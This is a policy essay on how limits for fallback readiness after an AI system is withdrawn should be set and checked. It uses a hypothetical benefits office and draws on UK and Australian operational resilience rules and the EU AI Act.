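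Standards bodies can help with methods, such as how many decisions to check and which claims count as backlog. Organisations can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the management system, so an office could have excellent procedures and still take 35 days to clear its backlog.

Claimants know when a delay goes from annoying them to making them miss a rent payment. But they also disagree. Someone with a simple claim and no savings wants a quick decision, while someone with a complicated disability claim may prefer to wait a week for a correct one. People who gave up after a wrongful refusal may have suffered most, but they are the hardest to consult.

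### When the operator bears only part of the harm

The operator has an incentive to choose lax limits because it pays for readiness but bears only part of the harm that readiness prevents. Suppose two extra caseworkers would cost the benefits office £80,000 a year and prevent an average of £200,000 of harm. Without them, the office would bear 30% of that harm, or £60,000, through appeals and compensation, and claimants would bear the rest. The office would therefore save £20,000 a year by not hiring, while claimants would lose £140,000. It would have a financial reason to hire only if it bore more than 40% of the harm.

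Gan and Gan find a similar effect in their simulation of staff who look for errors with an automated checker. With the checker of intermediate quality, an organisation that bears all the harm from missed errors keeps a capability of 2.46, measured as the squared d′ that training adds to an untrained person's ability. Its staff detect 50% of errors when the checker fails. An organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a capability of only 0.57, and its staff detect 23%.

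The second organisation also has more reason to resist the 50% floor on detection. The floor would add 0.117 to its costs per period, in the model's units, and nothing to the costs of the organisation that bears all the harm. The increase would be 0.030 with the weakest checker and 0.190 with the strongest. An organisation that used the intermediate checker and bore less than about 3.4% of the harm would never invest in skill if interruptions tended to last.

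Making the operator pay for more of the harm, for example through compensation for late decisions, would help but wouldn't replace a floor. With the strongest checker, even an organisation that already bears all the harm detects only 21.5% of errors at the start of an interruption, so liability can't raise detection above that level.

Competition might also encourage preparation. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 model by Bauer in which experts who are liable for mistakes can show customers that they are competent by keeping their fallback skill. This might help a bank attract customers, but it can't help a benefits office, whose claimants have nowhere else to apply.

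The 30% is hypothetical, like the model's other settings. An operator's real share would depend on its legal liability, how many people complain and whether customers can leave. The argument therefore explains why self-set limits may be too lax, but it doesn't estimate how lax they usually are.

### How UK finance divides the decision

In UK finance, each firm sets its own impact tolerances. The PRA requires the firm's board to approve and regularly review both the tolerances and a written self-assessment of whether the firm complies. Individual directors needn't be technical experts, but the board as a whole must know enough to challenge the managers. If a test shows that the firm would exceed a tolerance in some scenario, the board must judge whether that is acceptable and be able to explain its reasoning to supervisors. If the firm has a chief operations officer under the senior manager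 rules, that person should have overall responsibility for carrying out the policy.

A firm regulated by both the PRA and the FCA must consider separate tolerances for the same service, because the PRA protects policyholders and the soundness of firms, while the FCA protects consumers and markets. Firms objected during the consultation that this was impractical and burdensome. In their joint reply, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA kept the requirement because each regulator has its own legal objectives, but they let firms set both tolerances at the same point where appropriate. A firm may also concentrate on meeting the shorter tolerance if it shows that its plans would work for the longer one too. It must still take the longer tolerance into account when testing, because a short one can narrow the range of disruptions it considers.

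The benefits office has a similar conflict. Claimants want quick decisions and few wrongful refusals. Taxpayers also want few overpayments. An office with one limit on waiting and one on errors could meet both limits by approving every doubtful claim, if its total errors stayed below 5%. A claimants' body probably wouldn't object, but an auditor would. If the two set separate limits for wrongful refusals and overpayments, staff can't satisfy one group at the other's expense.

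Many firms had asked for more detail, but the Bank of England and the two regulators left the figures to firms. They replied that similar services may need different tolerances because firms have different clients. They also thought that directors who had to make the judgement themselves would make better decisions as they built up their firms' resilience, and they expected good practice to emerge over time.

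### What supervisors found in self-set limits

Before the March 2025 deadline for firms to stay within their tolerances, the FCA reported that firms had set a wide range of tolerances, with little explanation of when harm to consumers would become intolerable. It often had to ask firms what they meant. Most tolerances covered only time, although the FCA wanted firms to consider other measures, such as the types of customer affected or the value of transactions. A few firms had left services off their lists because they assumed competitors could look after the customers.

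A year after the deadline, the FCA saw "strong engagement and good progress" across all the requirements. HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on* reports that the regulator praised firms that used explicit assumptions and harm thresholds, with numerical measures other than time. But some firms still didn't distinguish the point at which a disruption would harm consumers from the point at which it would harm markets, according to Covington's *UK Operational Resilience Rules* (2026). Others stated that they could recover from any scenario, but gave no evidence that they had tested this enough. The FCA questioned whether their boards had enough assurance to sign such a statement.

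Tolerances can reasonably vary widely because clients differ. The missing explanations are more serious. Without them, a supervisor can't tell whether a firm chose a long tolerance because its clients can wait or because it wanted an easy limit. Neither the FCA's earlier observations nor Covington's summary gives the number of firms with each problem. The reviews concern how well firms justified and tested their limits, so they don't show that the limits were generally too lax.

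### Australia's power to change a tolerance

Australian firms also set their own limits, but the regulator can override them. The version of APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) in force since 1 July 2026 requires firms to set three tolerances for each critical operation: the longest disruption, the greatest data loss and the minimum level of service while the firm works by other means. The board must approve the tolerances, review test results and oversee the response.

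APRA can order a firm to review and change any tolerance. It can also set the tolerance itself, for one firm or a whole class of firms, where it finds a heightened risk or a material weakness. A limit the firm sets itself is therefore provisional, and a firm that chooses 40 days because 20 is inconvenient risks having APRA impose a limit, perhaps a shorter one than the firm could have justified.

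The minimum level of service is especially useful for withdrawal drills. APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) links it to a recovery level objective, the level of service a firm must restore to avoid unacceptable effects. Firms normally set this objective when returning to normal operations may take a long time, as it may after a real withdrawal. The benefits office could set a minimum of 600 claims a day from day 1, including every urgent claim. Under APRA's guidance, it would then work out the fewest people and other resources needed to meet that minimum.

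APRA can influence the test as well as the limit. Firms must hold a business continuity exercise every year, and APRA may require them to include a scenario that it chooses. A firm that chooses its own scenario might rehearse only an afternoon without its AI. Insurers must treat claims processing as critical unless they can justify doing otherwise, so APRA could require every insurer to rehearse a month without the AI that sorts its claims.

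These powers have little effect if nobody examines the fallback. APRA states that firms need credible fallback processes where AI supports critical operations, but it found that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI supplier. When it published these findings, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements at that stage. It can limit how long an insurer may struggle without its AI, but the insurer still sets the initial limit.

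### What current AI rules leave open

The EU's AI Act regulates the people who oversee AI more directly than the financial rules do, but it sets no threshold for taking work back. As Gan and Gan summarise, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how those people should stay competent when the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they are competent to work without it for a period.

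Staff can also be competent to oversee an AI without having the capacity to replace it. Suppose the benefits office has five supervisors who notice the AI's mistakes and can stop it at any time. They might well satisfy Article 26. But if the AI were withdrawn and each supervisor decided 21 claims a day, together they would decide only 105 of the 1,000 that arrive daily.

These duties don't yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. Shelby describes a May 2026 agreement to postpone them, but was writing before lawmakers had formally adopted the change. The National Law Review reported in July that the change had entered into force, with new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

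UK financial authorities instead apply their existing rules to AI, so a bank that uses a model in an important business service must already include the model in its tolerances and tests. In January 2026 the FCA began a long-term review of AI in retail finance, which raised the issue of the industry's dependence on a few suppliers. In May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable models). According to Shelby's summary, the statement restated what the authorities expect of firms facing attacks that use AI, including oversight of suppliers and the ability to recover. A bank could meet those expectations and still have nobody who can assess a loan when its own model is withdrawn.

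The UK can also supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and Shelby reports that commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be designated. The *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) anticipated the first designations later in 2026. Designation could make a supplier more reliable and withdrawals rarer, but it would not give a bank's staff any practice in working without the supplier.

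The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests. Such a test could give all firms the same scenario, such as losing a widely used model on the same day, and let each apply its own tolerances. The results would be easier to compare, and firms couldn't all plan to borrow the same outside experts. To measure whether people can take work back, the scenario would have to rule out switching to another model.

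### Local knowledge and uniform limits

A uniform limit makes offices easier to compare and is hard for any of them to weaken, but it may not suit any of them. Suppose one office decides emergency housing payments, where serious harm starts after a day, and another decides an annual heating grant, where it starts after 30 working days. If a legislature sets a ten-day limit for both, it lets people go without housing for nine days after serious harm starts, and it makes the grant office prepare for a much earlier deadline than is needed to prevent serious harm.

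A uniform ten-day limit can place a large burden on the grant office. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims a day and has 40 staff who learn at the same rate as those in the benefits office. After a withdrawal, its backlog grows by 160 claims a day. New claims wait more than ten days from about the 42nd working day, but more than 30 days only from about the 147th, some seven months in. If the office could train recruits in four months, 40 people might be enough under the 30-day limit that fits its claimants, but not under the uniform one.

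Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to let the operator propose its limits, but not to let it propose them without evidence or change them alone. An office that says its claimants can wait 30 days should be able to show what happened to people who waited that long. Outsiders can also set the method of measurement without setting the limits, for example by requiring every office to count inherited decisions in its backlog and have reviewers check at least 800 claims. The methods would then be comparable even where the limits differed.

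Uniform outside limits are easier to defend in some cases. Air passengers face about the same danger from a bad landing on any airline, so it makes sense for one regulator to set the minimum number of recent landings for all pilots. But the number of landings is a measure of practice rather than skill. Gan and Gan suggest deriving the minimum from the share of errors people must detect, which would give a caseworker who handles forged documents a different minimum from one who checks addresses.

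### Dividing the work between several parties

For the benefits office, a legislature or ministry could set minimum thresholds after hearing from claimants. The office would set stricter ones where its own evidence supports them, and someone independent would score the drill.

Suppose the floor allows no claim to wait more than five working days and no more than 5% of decisions to be wrong. The office keeps its own three-day limit because it knows some claimants miss a rent payment on the fourth day of waiting. With 47 people at work, the backlog never clears, but it grows so slowly that claims would stay under the floor's five-day limit for about ten months after the drill. The floor should therefore also require that, by a stated day, staff are completing more claims than arrive.

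Missing the floor has to have different consequences from missing a stricter limit that the office set for itself. If the ministry punishes an office for missing any limit, an office that takes four days will be punished if its limit was three days but not if it was five, so careful offices would soon relax their limits. CPS 230 has a mild form of this problem. A firm must notify APRA within 24 hours when a disruption to a critical operation goes outside tolerance, so a firm with stricter tolerances will have more to report. If the benefits office misses the floor, the ministry could order it to have staff handle some claims until it passes. If it misses only its own stricter limit, the result should be a plan for improvement and no penalty.

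The scorer would choose the sample of decisions, count the backlog and decide which claims are really "waiting for documents". Under CPS 230, internal auditors already have to assure the board that the firm's testing is adequate and that staff carried it out satisfactorily. They know the organisation well, but they share an employer with the people they are checking. APRA also found that many audit teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI. Its guidance suggests that boards may add outside expert opinion.

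An outside scorer is independent only if the office can't easily replace it. If the manager hires the scorer each year, a firm that reports failures may lose the next contract. The ministry could instead appoint and pay the scorer for several years at a time. The scorer would need some knowledge of benefits law, because judging whether a decision is wrong takes the same skill as making it. If nearly everyone with that skill works for the office, the ministry may have to borrow caseworkers from another region, preferably one that still decides some claims by hand.
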